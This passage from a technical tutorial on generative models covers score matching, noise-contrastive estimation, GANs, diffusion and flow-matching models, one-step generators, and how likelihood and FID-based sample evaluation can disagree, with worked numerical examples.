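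The integration by parts fails there too. A single source s, spread evenly between −1 and 1, has E[s²] = 1/3. For the bell-curve model, the true distance between the scores is θ²/6, which is smallest at θ = 0. The formula gives θ²/6 − θ, which is smallest at θ = 3. The extra −θ comes from the two edges, whose contribution the derivation assumed to be zero.

### Denoising score matching

Blurring the data removes the sharp edges. It also avoids the second derivatives in Hyvärinen's formula, which take a lot of computation for a large network because there is one for every coordinate, or 12,288 for the small colour image. In 2011, Pascal Vincent showed that a network trained to remove noise learns a score.

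We take a data point x, draw ε from a standard normal distribution and form x̃ = x + σε. Given x, the noisy point follows a bell curve around x, and the gradient of its log density is

−(x̃ − x)/σ² = −ε/σ.

Denoising score matching trains a network to predict −ε/σ from x̃ alone, with squared error as the loss. The network can't recover ε exactly, because many combinations of x and ε give the same x̃. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of −ε/σ over those combinations.

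This average is the score of the noisy data. The noisy density p_σ(x̃) is the average of p_σ(x̃|x) over data points x, so its gradient is the average of p_σ(x̃|x) · (−ε/σ). Dividing this gradient by p_σ(x̃) gives the gradient of log p_σ(x̃), which by Bayes' rule equals the average of −ε/σ given x̃. The University of Washington lecture notes *L17 denoising* derive the same result from score matching on the noisy data, completing the square to show that the two losses differ only by a constant.

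Suppose x follows a standard normal distribution and σ = 1. The noisy points then have variance 2, so their score is −x̃/2. At x̃ = 2, the best guess for the clean point is 1, as in the variational autoencoder example. The best guess for the noise is also 1, so the predicted score is −1, which matches −x̃/2.

A network trained this way learns the score of p_σ, not of p. Reducing σ brings the two scores closer, but it also increases the variance of the target −ε/σ, which makes training noisier. Blurring helps with the diamond because the blurred density is smooth and positive everywhere, and its score points inwards near the old edges, so it differs from the score of the blurred square. Diffusion models, the subject of the next section, train one network on many values of σ.

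Neither version of score matching estimates Z. If an energy-based model trained this way fits well, we can use it to estimate how many times more probable one image is than another, but not to calculate either image's code length in bits.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, introduced a method that does estimate the constant. It mixes the data with artificial noise from a known density p_n and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Suppose there are ν noise points for every data point. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a point u came from the data are

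p(u)/[ν p_n(u)].

The log odds are therefore log p(u) − log p_n(u) − log ν. We know p_n and ν, so a classifier with the right log odds gives us the density. For example, suppose there are as many noise samples as data samples. If the noise density at a point is 0.1 and the odds there are 2 to 1 in favour of data, the data density is 0.2.

To fit an energy-based model, we write log p_θ(u) = f_θ(u) + c, where the free parameter c replaces −log Z, and substitute this into the formula for the classifier's log odds. We then fit θ and c together by ordinary logistic regression. Maximum likelihood could not learn c, because a larger c always raises the likelihood. In the classifier, a larger c also raises the odds that the noise points are data, and the loss penalises this. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and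 Hyvärinen, 2012) proves that with unlimited data and a flexible enough function, the best classifier gives exactly log p, so its density integrates to one even though training does not require it.

We can check this on the diamond, using a model that is e^c inside it and zero outside, and noise that is uniform over the enclosing square, with density 1/8. With 1,000 points of each kind, all the data points and about 500 noise points fall inside the diamond. The odds there are 2 to 1, so e^c = 2 × 1/8 = 1/4, which is correct. If the noise covered only the small square that fits inside the diamond, the rest of the diamond would have data but no noise to compare it with, and the odds there would be infinite. The theorem therefore requires p_n to be positive wherever p is.

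Gutmann's *NCE and its Generalizations* uses the Gaussian as an example, with f_θ(u) = −θu²/2. If the true θ is 1, the classifier has to learn both θ and c, whose correct value is −½ log 2π, or about −0.92.

The choice of noise affects how much data the method needs. If the noise had the same distribution as the data and the model were already normalised, the variance of the estimates would be 1 + 1/ν times that of maximum likelihood, which is double for ν = 1 and 10% more for ν = 10. For other noise distributions the extra variance is usually larger, but it still disappears as ν grows. In Gutmann and Hyvärinen's simulations with four mixed sources and Gaussian noise, raising ν from 1 to 10 reduced the squared error by 53%, and raising it to 100 reduced the error by another 18%. Estimating c as well made almost no difference to the other parameters.

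Noise-contrastive estimation needs more noise samples per data point as the number of dimensions grows. With this ratio, ν, held fixed, the method's error grew relative to that of maximum likelihood as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 80. Setting ν to between half the number of dimensions and the full number kept the error at about two to four times that of maximum likelihood. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that is easy to sample, has a known density and resembles the data in some respect, such as its covariance. They explain that if the noise is too different from the data, the classifier can succeed without learning much about the data.

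### Two distant clusters

Score matching has trouble estimating the proportions of data in well-separated clusters. For example, in a mixture of two bell curves with variance 1 and centres at −5 and 5, the score at x is an average of the two curves' scores, weighted by the probability that x belongs to each. Near −5, that probability is almost exactly 1 for the left cluster, whether the cluster contains half of the data or a tenth. Changing the proportions from 50:50 to 10:90 noticeably affects the score only near the midpoint, and just three points in 100,000 lie within 1 of it.

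Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, calculated J for two such clusters with equal weights in the data and various weights in the model. The KL divergences beside their results can be calculated from the weights alone because the clusters barely overlap.

| Model's weight for one cluster (true value 0.5) | Score distance J | KL divergence |
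|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0000000012 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.000000038 | 0.51 |
| 0.001 | 0.00000076 | 2.76 |

A model that gives almost no probability to half of the data thus has a score distance below one millionth. The reverse error is just as hard to detect. When the data had one cluster and the model put half of its probability on a distant second cluster, J was 0.000000055.

This doesn't contradict Hyvärinen's theorem, because J is still zero only for the right weights. But any real data set is too small for such tiny differences in J to matter. *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (2022) attributes the problem to the same property that makes the score convenient, which is that it describes the local slope of the density but not how probable one region is relative to another. Counting the points in each cluster is enough to recover this missing information. *Learning deep kernels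 for exponential family densities* (2018) suggests running a clustering algorithm, fitting a separate model to each cluster and weighting each model by its cluster's number of points. This works when the clusters are obvious.

Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, explain when a small score distance guarantees a good density. For a data distribution p and a model q,

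KL(p‖q) ≤ C(q) × the average squared distance between their scores.

C(q) is the log-Sobolev constant of the model. It also determines how quickly Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts in the direction of the score, converges to q. For a standard normal distribution, C is 1/2. If q has two distant clusters, the walk almost never crosses the gap between them, and C is very large. In the middle row of the table, the average squared distance is twice J, so C must be at least 6.7 million.

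Koehler and colleagues also compared the methods' errors in the limit of large samples. Their test density resembles two standard bell curves centred at −a and a, and the model has an extra parameter that shifts probability from one to the other. For some combination of the parameters, the variance of score matching is at least c·e^(a²/8) times that of maximum likelihood, where c is a constant. Moving the peaks from a = 2 to a = 7 multiplies this bound by about 280. Score matching also deteriorated rapidly in simulations with 100,000 data points.

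Without the extra parameter, score matching did about as well as maximum likelihood on the same two-peaked data. The problem therefore arises when the peaks are far apart and the model is flexible enough to change their weights, as neural networks are. Koehler and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units for 300,000 steps on fresh samples from two distant bell curves. The network learned the shape of each curve almost perfectly but got their relative weights wrong. Score matching also did badly on a single peak with rapid ripples, because the slope of such a density is hard to fit.

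### Noise too far from the data

Noise-contrastive estimation doesn't have this problem with clusters if the noise covers both of them. The classifier compares each cluster with the same known density, so a cluster with a tenth of the data gets lower odds than one with nine tenths. However, it is difficult to find noise close enough to the data.

Noise-contrastive estimation can fail when the noise is very different from the data, which Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their toy example, the data follow a bell curve with standard deviation one millionth, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the model has a single parameter. The chance that a noise point falls within one standard deviation of the data's centre is less than one in a million. With 10,000 samples, the classifier can therefore separate the two sets almost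 perfectly even when its density ratio is badly wrong, and the resulting estimate was far from the truth. Increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

Rhodes and colleagues found that the method usually works when the KL divergence from data to noise is below about 20 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). This limit is severe for images. On 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet, TarFlow beat the previous best model by 0.21 bits per dimension, or about 1,800 nats per image. If we take both scores at face value, even that previous best model would have been much too far from the data to serve as noise.

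Their remedy is to divide the gap into smaller ones. They mix data points with noise points in gradually changing proportions, which gives a chain of intermediate distributions p₁, p₂ and so on between the data p₀ and the noise p_m. A separate classifier compares each neighbouring pair, and the product of the estimated ratios is the ratio we want:

p₀/p_m = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × ⋯ × (p_{m−1}/p_m).

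With the same 10,000 samples, this solved the toy problem almost exactly. However, each classifier trains only on points from its own pair but has to produce sensible outputs for points from the whole chain. This was not a problem in Rhodes and colleagues' experiments, but they think it needs further analysis.

### Intermediate noise levels and cluster weights

Intermediate distributions also help score matching. Adding noise with standard deviation 5 to the clusters at −5 and 5 raises each cluster's variance to 26 and makes them overlap. About a tenth of the noisy points fall within a distance of 1 from the midpoint, compared with three in 100,000 before. At the midpoint, the score is 0 for equal weights and about 0.15 for weights of 10:90. The noise doesn't change the weights, so a network that learns this score has learned something about the original weights.

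Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, turned this idea into a guarantee. They define a sensitivity index L as the smallest value of

(score error averaged over all noise levels)/(error in the weight)²,

taken over all possible wrong weights. The squared error in the weight is then at most the average score error divided by L. For two bell curves of equal, round shape, they proved a lower bound on L that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. With centres 9 standard deviations apart, the squared weight error is at most about 2.7 times the score error.

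The guarantee concerns the scores, and the score of the noisy distribution can depend more strongly on the weights than the score of the clean one. This is consistent with the rule that adding noise can't create information, because the noisy points still contain less information about the weights than the clean ones.

Dennehy and colleagues also ran a test on real data, using compressed codes of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of which were ones. When a diffusion model used a standard sequence of noise levels, the proportion of ones it generated had a relative error of 1%. They then changed the sequence so that the model spent less time at the informative levels, which made L ten times smaller. The relative error rose to 31%, but the individual digits looked about as good as before, so looking at samples would not have revealed the mistake.

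Their evidence is about samples, and the problem may remain for density estimation. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) notes that the training loss averages over noise levels, including low ones where the clusters are still separate and the model can get their weights wrong. Matching second derivatives of the log density doesn't help. The two papers are compatible, because a diffusion sampler passes through the informative noise levels while generating an image. Estimating the density of clean data uses the network's output at the lowest noise level, where score matching hardly constrains the clusters' weights.

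The theory also covers only simple cases so far. According to *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026), Qin and Risteski proved in 2024 that a form of score matching with many noise levels can find the centres of bell-curve clusters with a reasonable amount of data, but they assumed the weights (each cluster's share of the data) were known. Dennehy and colleagues studied the weights with the clusters fixed. Neither result covers the case where both the centres and the weights are unknown. The 2026 paper studies a version of that case, in which each data point follows one of several linear relationships and both the relationships and their proportions are unknown.

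## Sampling: adversarial networks and diffusion models

A sampler doesn't have to compute how probable its outputs are, which leaves more freedom in designing and training the network. But researchers can't report a held-out likelihood for many samplers, so they need other tests.

### What makes samples good

Good samples have to meet three separate demands: each should be plausible, together they should cover the data in the right proportions, and they should be new instead of copies of training examples. A generator that fills only the small square inside the diamond produces plausible points but misses half of the data. One that fills the enclosing square covers all the data, but half of its points are impossible. One that repeats its training examples produces plausible points that cover the data, but none of them are new.

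The usual score for image generators is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), whose classifier, Inception, computes 2,048 features per image. As Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, the FID compares only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^(1/2)).

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature with standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)².

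Two distributions can share these statistics and still differ. If we use the two coordinates of the diamond as features, each has mean 0 and variance 1/3, and they are uncorrelated. A round bell curve with the same means and variances has a Fréchet distance of zero from the diamond, although about 16% of the points drawn from it fall outside the diamond.

FID also combines plausibility and coverage in one number, while precision and recall measure them separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of feature space where real images lie, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region of the generated ones. The small square has precision 1 and recall 1/2, and the enclosing square has precision 1/2 and recall 1. For photographs, nobody knows these regions, so researchers usually estimate each one by drawing a ball around every image's feature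 vector, reaching to one of its nearest neighbours, and combining the balls. By this estimate, real ImageNet photographs held out from training have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66 in Yang and colleagues' comparison, so a perfect generator would not score 1 either.

Precision and recall don't measure proportions. A generator that puts 90% of its points in one corner of the diamond can still score 1 on both if the remaining points cover the rest.

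None of these scores detects copying. On ImageNet, researchers compute FID against the training set, so a generator that replayed the entire training set would score a perfect 0, while the held-out photographs score 1.68. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) shows samples beside the nearest training image to check for copies. This exposes exact copies but can miss a copy shifted by a few pixels, which can be far from its original in pixel-by-pixel distance.

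### Adversarial networks

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a method that trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a data point G(z). The discriminator D receives a point and outputs the probability that it came from the data. Training adjusts D to raise the following value and G to lower it:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over data + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over noise.

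Let p_g be the distribution of the generator's output. For a fixed generator, we can find the best discriminator separately at each point. A point x contributes p(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)). Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives

D*(x) = p(x)/[p(x) + p_g(x)].

To see what the generator minimises when the discriminator is at its best, let m be the average of the two densities, (p + p_g)/2. Then D* = p/(2m) and 1 − D* = p_g/(2m). Substituting these gives

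V(D*, G) = −log 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(p_g‖m).

The two divergences add up to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when p_g = p and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. At the optimum, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere.

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) points out that even in this ideal case, the generator does not maximise likelihood. In the example of the two squares, the forward KL divergence is log 2 for the enclosing square and infinite for the small one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.22 for both, so a generator that misses half of the data incurs only a modest penalty.

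An adversarial network also provides no density. The change-of-variables formula for flows requires an invertible function, and G is usually not invertible. If z has 100 numbers and the image has 12,288, the outputs lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, which has no volume in the image space and therefore no density there. The discriminator estimates the ratio of p to p_g, but we can't recover p from that ratio because we don't know p_g, whereas in noise-contrastive estimation we know the noise density.

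Goodfellow and colleagues estimated likelihoods indirectly, by placing a small bell curve on each generated sample and calculating the resulting density at test images. Their model scored 225 on handwritten digits, against 214 for the best competing model. They warned that this estimate has fairly high variance and performs badly in high dimensions.

The proof that p_g approaches p assumes that the discriminator is optimal at every step and that training can adjust p_g directly. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) repeats the second assumption. In practice, training alternates small updates to the two networks' parameters, and p_g can fail to cover all of p.

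Suppose the generator fills only the small square inside the diamond. The best discriminator then outputs 1/3 inside the small square and 1 in the rest of the diamond. If we hold this discriminator fixed and keep training the generator, it does best by moving all of its output out of the small square. Once the discriminator is retrained, the small square becomes the neglected region. The generator's loss doesn't compare its samples with each other, so it doesn't reward variety directly. In the extreme case, which Goodfellow and colleagues call "the Helvetica scenario", many values of z produce the same output.

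Training can also stall when real and generated data don't overlap. The best discriminator then outputs 1 on all real data and 0 on all generated data. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) identifies this as a practical problem. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 no matter how far apart the two sets are, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the generated data. As a partial remedy early in training, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed maximising log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). If the discriminator gives a generated sample a 0.001 probability of being real, the gradient with respect to the discriminator's log odds has size 0.001 under the original loss and 0.999 under the new one.

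Despite these difficulties, adversarial networks became strong image generators. StyleGAN-XL reached an FID of 2.30 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, generating each image in a single pass through the network.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models use ordinary regression instead of training two networks against each other. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced them in 2015, Ho and colleagues simplified the training in 2020, and Song and colleagues described the method in continuous time in 2021.

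The noising process gradually destroys the data. At time t, a data point x has become

x_t = x + √t ε,

where ε comes from a standard normal distribution. At t = 0 the point is clean, and at a large time T it is almost pure noise. Many versions also shrink x as they add noise, which only rescales the process.

To train the model, we draw a data point, a time t and noise ε, and give the network x_t and t. The network predicts ε, with squared error as the loss. Dividing the prediction by −√t gives the score s_t of the noisy data, by the result on denoising score matching. One network learns the scores at all noise levels.

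Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues derived their objective from an evidence lower bound in which a fixed noising process replaces the learned encoder of a variational autoencoder. The bound determines how much weight each noise level gets. Ho and colleagues dropped these weights and counted errors in the predicted noise equally at all levels because this produced better images.

To generate a point, we start with pure noise and run the process backwards in small steps of length Δ. The stochastic version moves the point along the score and adds a little fresh noise ε′:

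x_{t−Δ} = x_t + s_t(x_t) Δ + √Δ ε′.

The deterministic version takes half the step along the score and adds no noise:

x_{t−Δ} = x_t + ½ s_t(x_t) Δ.

We can check both on data that follow a standard normal distribution. At time t the variance is 1 + t, so a step of Δ back in time has to reduce it by Δ. The score is −x/(1 + t). The full step along the score reduces the variance by about 2Δ, and the fresh noise adds Δ back. The half step reduces it by Δ directly. Individual points follow different paths in the two versions, but as Δ approaches zero, both give the same distribution at each time.

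The deterministic version is an ordinary differential equation. It links each data point to exactly one noise point, so it works like a normalizing flow and provides a likelihood:

log p₀(x₀) = log p_T(x_T) − ½ ∫ div s_t(x_t) dt, with t from 0 to T.

The divergence, div s_t, adds up how fast each component of the score changes along its own coordinate, and the integral measures how much the path stretches or squeezes space. In the example, a noise point at x = 2 at time T = 3 travels back to x = 1 at time 0. The log density of the noisy distribution at 2 is −2.11. The integral contributes log 2, or 0.69, which gives −1.42, the correct log density of the standard normal distribution at 1. For an image, this calculation takes many network evaluations, and the divergence usually has to be estimated with random vectors.

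### Flow matching and the need for many steps

Flow matching, described in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (Geng, Deng and colleagues, 2025), trains a network to predict a velocity. It mixes a data point x with noise ε along a straight line, z_t = (1 − t)x + tε, so the velocity along the line is ε − x. Lines from many pairs of x and ε pass through the same point z_t at time t, and the network learns their average velocity there, v(z_t, t). To generate a sample, we start from noise at t = 1 and follow the learned velocity back to t = 0.

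The velocity contains the same information as a denoiser. An identity in *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026), rewritten so that time runs from data to noise, is

average of x given z_t = z_t − t v(z_t, t).

One step is not enough to generate a sample. At t = 1, z_t is pure noise, so the average of x given z_t is the average of the whole data set. One full-length step from any noise point therefore lands on that average, which for photographs is a blurry image.

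Suppose the data take only the values −1 and 1, equally often. We start at the noise value 0.5 and use the exact velocity. One step lands on 0, which is not a data value. Two steps land on 0.46, and four steps land on 1.00. The path is curved, so a sampler needs short steps to follow it.

This sampler produces only −1 and 1. Likewise, for any finite training set, the network with the lowest possible training loss sends almost every noise point to a training example. A diffusion model produces new images only because its network doesn't reach this minimum.

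### Guidance

Most large image generators take a class label or a text description c as an extra input. Classifier-free guidance uses the difference between the velocities with and without this input. It replaces the velocity by

ω v(z_t, t | c) + (1 − ω) v(z_t, t).

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary conditional model, and a larger ω exaggerates the effect of the label. In terms of scores, Bayes' rule shows that guidance follows the score of a distribution proportional to

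p_t(x|c) · p_t(c|x)^(ω−1)

at each noise level. The second factor favours points that clearly belong to the class. With ω = 3, a point that has a 90% probability of being a dog gains a factor of (0.9/0.5)², or about 3.2, over an ambiguous point with 50%.

Guidance therefore deliberately changes the distribution, but it can greatly improve the pictures. In a small one-step model trained by Geng and colleagues, the FID was 61.1 without guidance, 15.5 at ω = 3 and 20.8 at ω = 5. A plausible reason for the initial improvement is that an imperfect model spreads some probability over bad images, and guidance removes many of them. Consistent with this, *Improved Mean Flows* (Geng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models, longer training and more sampling steps generally favour weaker guidance.

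Too much guidance makes images more typical of their class than real photographs are. In *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a fast generator to imitate a diffusion model under two guidance settings. After this stage, the weaker guidance gave an FID of 5.2 and an inception score of 206. The stronger guidance raised the inception score to 449, nearly double the 232 that real photographs get, but worsened the FID to 10.4.

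SiT-XL/2, a widely used diffusion-style model, similarly trades coverage for plausibility. With guidance, its precision is 0.81 and its recall is 0.60, compared with 0.75 and 0.66 for real photographs.

### Few-step and one-step generators

SiT-XL/2 takes 250 steps to make a picture, and guidance doubles the number of network evaluations to 500. Distillation reduces this number by training a student network to reproduce in a few steps what a teacher network does in many. In progressive distillation, which Salimans and Ho proposed in 2022, each student learns to match two of its teacher's steps with one, which halves the number of steps, and then becomes the teacher of the next student.

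Xu and Wang combined distillation with adversarial training. Their student model first learns selected points along the teacher's paths. In the second stage, a discriminator compares the student's final output with real data, without the teacher. This stage reduced the FID of their three-step generator from 5.23 to 1.11. The FID was 1.15 with two steps and 1.47 with one. The three-step generator's recall of 0.69 suggests that adversarial training need not destroy coverage when it starts from a distilled model.

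Mean flows do without a teacher. The network learns the average velocity u over a whole stretch of the path, from t back to r, so that a single step can cover it:

(t − r) u(z_t, r, t) = ∫ v(z_τ, τ) dτ, with τ from r to t.

Computing this integral during training would take too long. Geng and colleagues differentiate both sides with respect to t and rearrange the terms:

u = v − (t − r) du/dt.

The right side needs only the velocity at one point and a derivative of the network, so it can be used as a regression target. In the example with two data values, the path from 0.5 ends at 1. The average velocity over the path is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, while the velocity at the start is +0.5. A single step therefore has to go in the opposite direction from the one the ordinary velocity would give. In Geng and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a network trained by plain flow matching had an FID of 329 when it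 sampled in one step. Training the same network with mean flows lowered this to 61, before guidance and scaling up.

In May 2025, the full-size model reached 3.43 in one step. The best earlier model of its kind that used a single network evaluation had reached 10.60. *Improved Mean Flows* lowered the score to 1.72 by making the training target independent of the network's own predictions and giving the network the guidance strength as an input.

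Several methods from 2026 don't follow a diffusion path. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, pull each generated sample towards nearby real data and push it away from other generated samples, then train the network to output the shifted point. The pull and push cancel when the generated and real distributions match, but they can also cancel when the distributions differ. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 for W-Flow, which also trains without a teacher model.

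Most of these models generate codes, which the decoder of a pretrained autoencoder turns into pixels. Generating pixels directly is harder. In an ablation in *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026), a network that predicted the average velocity had an FID of 165 at 256 by 256 pixels, while one that predicted a clean image had 9.6. *CrossFlow* (2026) reports an FID of 1.62 for a one-step model that starts in the space of codes and outputs pixels without a separate decoder.

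Yang and colleagues used the FID formula itself as a training loss. A single training batch is too small to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features, so they kept a running average over recent batches. Additional training with this loss lowered the FID of several one-step generators to 0.72. It used only the means and covariances of real images' features, not the images themselves.

The table shows published results for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. GenFirst had the lowest FID among the many-step models in Xu and Wang's comparison.

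| Images | Published | Steps | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 2022 | 1 | 2.30 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 2024 | 250 | 2.06 |
| Mean flows | May 2025 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Mean flows, longer training | May 2025 | 2 | 2.20 |
| Improved mean flows | December 2025 | 1 | 1.72 |
| Drifting | February 2026 | 1 | 1.54 |
| Improved mean flows with FID loss | April 2026 | 1 | 0.72 |
| W-Flow | May 2026 | 1 | 1.29 |
| GenFirst | August 2026 | 250 | 0.97 |
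| Xu and Wang's generator | September 2026 | 3 | 1.11 |
| Held-out real photographs | – | – | 1.68 |

Many of these generators have a better FID than real photographs, but in a study by Yang and colleagues, people still chose real photographs more often than images from the strongest generator tested. More sampling steps can also improve pictures while worsening the FID. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) found that going from 1 to 25 steps raised the FID of improved mean flows from 3.85 to 5.62. The inception score and PickScore, a learned model of human preferences, both improved.

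Part of the problem is that FID depends on a single old classifier. Yang and colleagues therefore computed the Fréchet distance with six encoders, divided each result by the distance for held-out photographs, and averaged the ratios. Real photographs score 1 by definition. SiT-XL/2 scored 8.4 and the drifting model 10.9, although the drifting model had the better FID.

A better encoder does not solve this by itself. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against DINOv2, a more modern encoder, until the generated images were about as close to the training set as real photographs were. A generated lizard became hard to tell from a photograph, but a typewriter still had an implausible keyboard. *AdvFD* (2026) calls this kind of overfitting "Fréchet hacking" and adds an encoder that changes along with the generator.

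Feng and colleagues instead trained against ten encoders at once and gave the most weight to those on which the generator did worst. They evaluated their one-step generator with fourteen encoders and a different distance, again scaled so that real photographs score 1. It scored 1.30, compared with 2.05 for the previous best. The generator's images also scored higher than real photographs on PickScore in 63.6% of classes, though PickScore is a learned preference model and so only a proxy for human judgement.

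They applied the same method to FLUX.2 [klein], a text-to-image model with 4 billion parameters that normally takes four steps. After about 90 GPU-hours of training, the model needed only one. Its score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their descriptions, rose from 0.794 to 0.826, but it became slightly worse at producing the right number of objects.

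## Why good densities and good samples come apart

Theis and colleagues argued in 2015 that for data with many dimensions, a model's average log-likelihood and the visual quality of its samples are largely independent. They based this on two easily built models, one with an excellent density and terrible samples and one with the reverse.

### A model that is 99% noise

Let g be a good density model of photographs and n a density for pure static, in which every colour value is random. The first model mixes them:

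q(x) = 0.01 g(x) + 0.99 n(x).

To sample from q, we draw from g one time in a hundred and from n otherwise, so 99% of the samples are static. But n(x) is never negative, so q(x) is at least 0.01 g(x), and

log q(x) ≥ log g(x) − log 100 = log g(x) − 4.61.

The mixture therefore loses at most 4.61 nats on any image. That is about 0.002 bits per dimension for a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 colour values, and about 0.0005 for a 64 by 64 image. Papers usually report bits per dimension to two decimals, so a loss this small would rarely change the reported figure.

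The second model is a lookup table that outputs a random training image. Every sample is a real photograph, but any photograph outside the table has probability zero, so the held-out log-likelihood is minus infinity. Spreading a little probability around each stored image hardly helps. Suppose we put a bell curve with a standard deviation of one colour level around each stored value, and a new photograph typically differs from the nearest stored one by 20 levels. The code length is then about 290 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for storing the raw values.

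We can also replace the static in the first model with the lookup table. This third model has nearly the same likelihood as g, and all its samples look good, but 99% of them are copies. So passing both tests doesn't prove that a model can produce new images.

Text models can have a flaw like this mixture's without anyone designing it. Suppose a language model is perfect except that it replaces each token with a random one 1% of the time. This raises its perplexity by at most about 1%, but a 1,000-token text it generates contains ten random tokens on average, and only about one such text in 23,000 has none.

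A loss of 4.61 nats per image is not small until we divide it by 3,072. Anyone who has g can detect the loss by comparing g with the mixture, because it is nearly the same on every photograph. But researchers compare models with other models, and those differences are much larger. TarFlow's lead on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet was about 1,800 nats per image, and it would still be about 1,795 if we replaced 99% of TarFlow's samples with static.

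Finally, a perfect density model has perfect samples, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the error when the model is imperfect. The total variation distance between p and q is at most √(KL(p‖q)/2), so a KL divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.1. For 32 by 32 colour images, 0.02 nats is about 0.00001 bits per dimension. Nobody can check whether a model of photographs is this close, because the entropy of the data is unknown.

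Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues (2019) also argue in *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* that a separate check of the samples would be redundant with unlimited data and model capacity. Any probability a model put in the wrong place would be missing from the right place, which would lower the likelihood. Real models must put some probability outside the training set to generalise. The quality of their samples depends on where they put it, but the likelihood measures only how much they put there.

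### Estimating a density from samples

The first adversarial network's score of 225 on handwritten digits came from a Parzen window estimate, a density made by placing a small bell curve on each generated sample.

Theis and colleagues tested the estimate on samples whose quality they knew. Samples from the true distribution, which were training images, scored 243. They then used k-means, which divides the images into clusters and averages each cluster, and treated the averages as samples. Although these averages summarize the data only crudely, they scored 313, better than the training images.

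In d dimensions, the squared distance between two independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2d, while the squared distance from a draw to the centre averages d. This suggests that an average of images is closer to a new image than another real image is, and the Parzen estimate is higher when samples are closer to the new images.

Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) used normalizing flows as generators in *Flow-GAN*, which let them check Parzen estimates against exact likelihoods. On CIFAR-10, their three models had exact code lengths of 3.54, 4.21 and 8.53 bits per dimension. The Parzen estimates were 7.82, 7.79 and 8.28, which are much closer together and rank the second model ahead of the first.

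### The direction of the divergence

The choice of divergence determines which errors count. Suppose a sampler for the diamond from the opening section is correct except that its first source, s₁, is always positive. Its points fill half the diamond evenly, so its divergences are the same as for the small square. KL(p‖q) is infinite, KL(q‖p) is 0.69 nats and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22 nats.

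If the sampler instead draws a negative s₁ one time in a hundred, the forward divergence falls from infinity to 1.61 nats, while the reverse divergence falls only from 0.69 to 0.64. The two samplers produce almost the same points, but only the second has a finite held-out log-likelihood.

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, argued that the reverse divergence is the right target when the only purpose is to generate realistic samples. He imagined a person who judges samples one at a time. His first assumption is that a sample looks worse the more it surprises the viewer, and his second is that the viewer's expectations match the data distribution p. The average surprise is then

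average of −log p(x), with x drawn from the model q.

A model could minimise surprise by always producing the single most probable image. To prevent that, Huszár also rewards variety, measured by the entropy of q. Surprise minus entropy equals KL(q‖p).

Researchers also use both terms to evaluate text generators. They often measure the perplexity of generated text under a separate language model, which corresponds to Huszár's surprise term, and check the text's entropy to catch repetition. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used this measure to compare several kinds of text diffusion model. Masked diffusion, which fills in hidden tokens, had the best likelihood as models grew. Other kinds could be preferable in practice because they sampled more efficiently, so the paper warns against choosing between them by held-out perplexity alone.

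Whether it matters that a model misses part of the data depends on how the model is used. The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel gives the example of turning a low-resolution photograph into a sharp one. Many sharp versions are possible, and one good version may be more useful than an accurate distribution over all of them.

Huszár did not propose training on the reverse divergence directly. A list of training images gives p no probability anywhere between the images, so any smooth model has an infinite reverse divergence from the list. He turned to a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence with a weight π between 0 and 1:

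JS_π(p‖q) = π KL(p‖m) + (1 − π) KL(q‖m), where m = πp + (1 − π)q.

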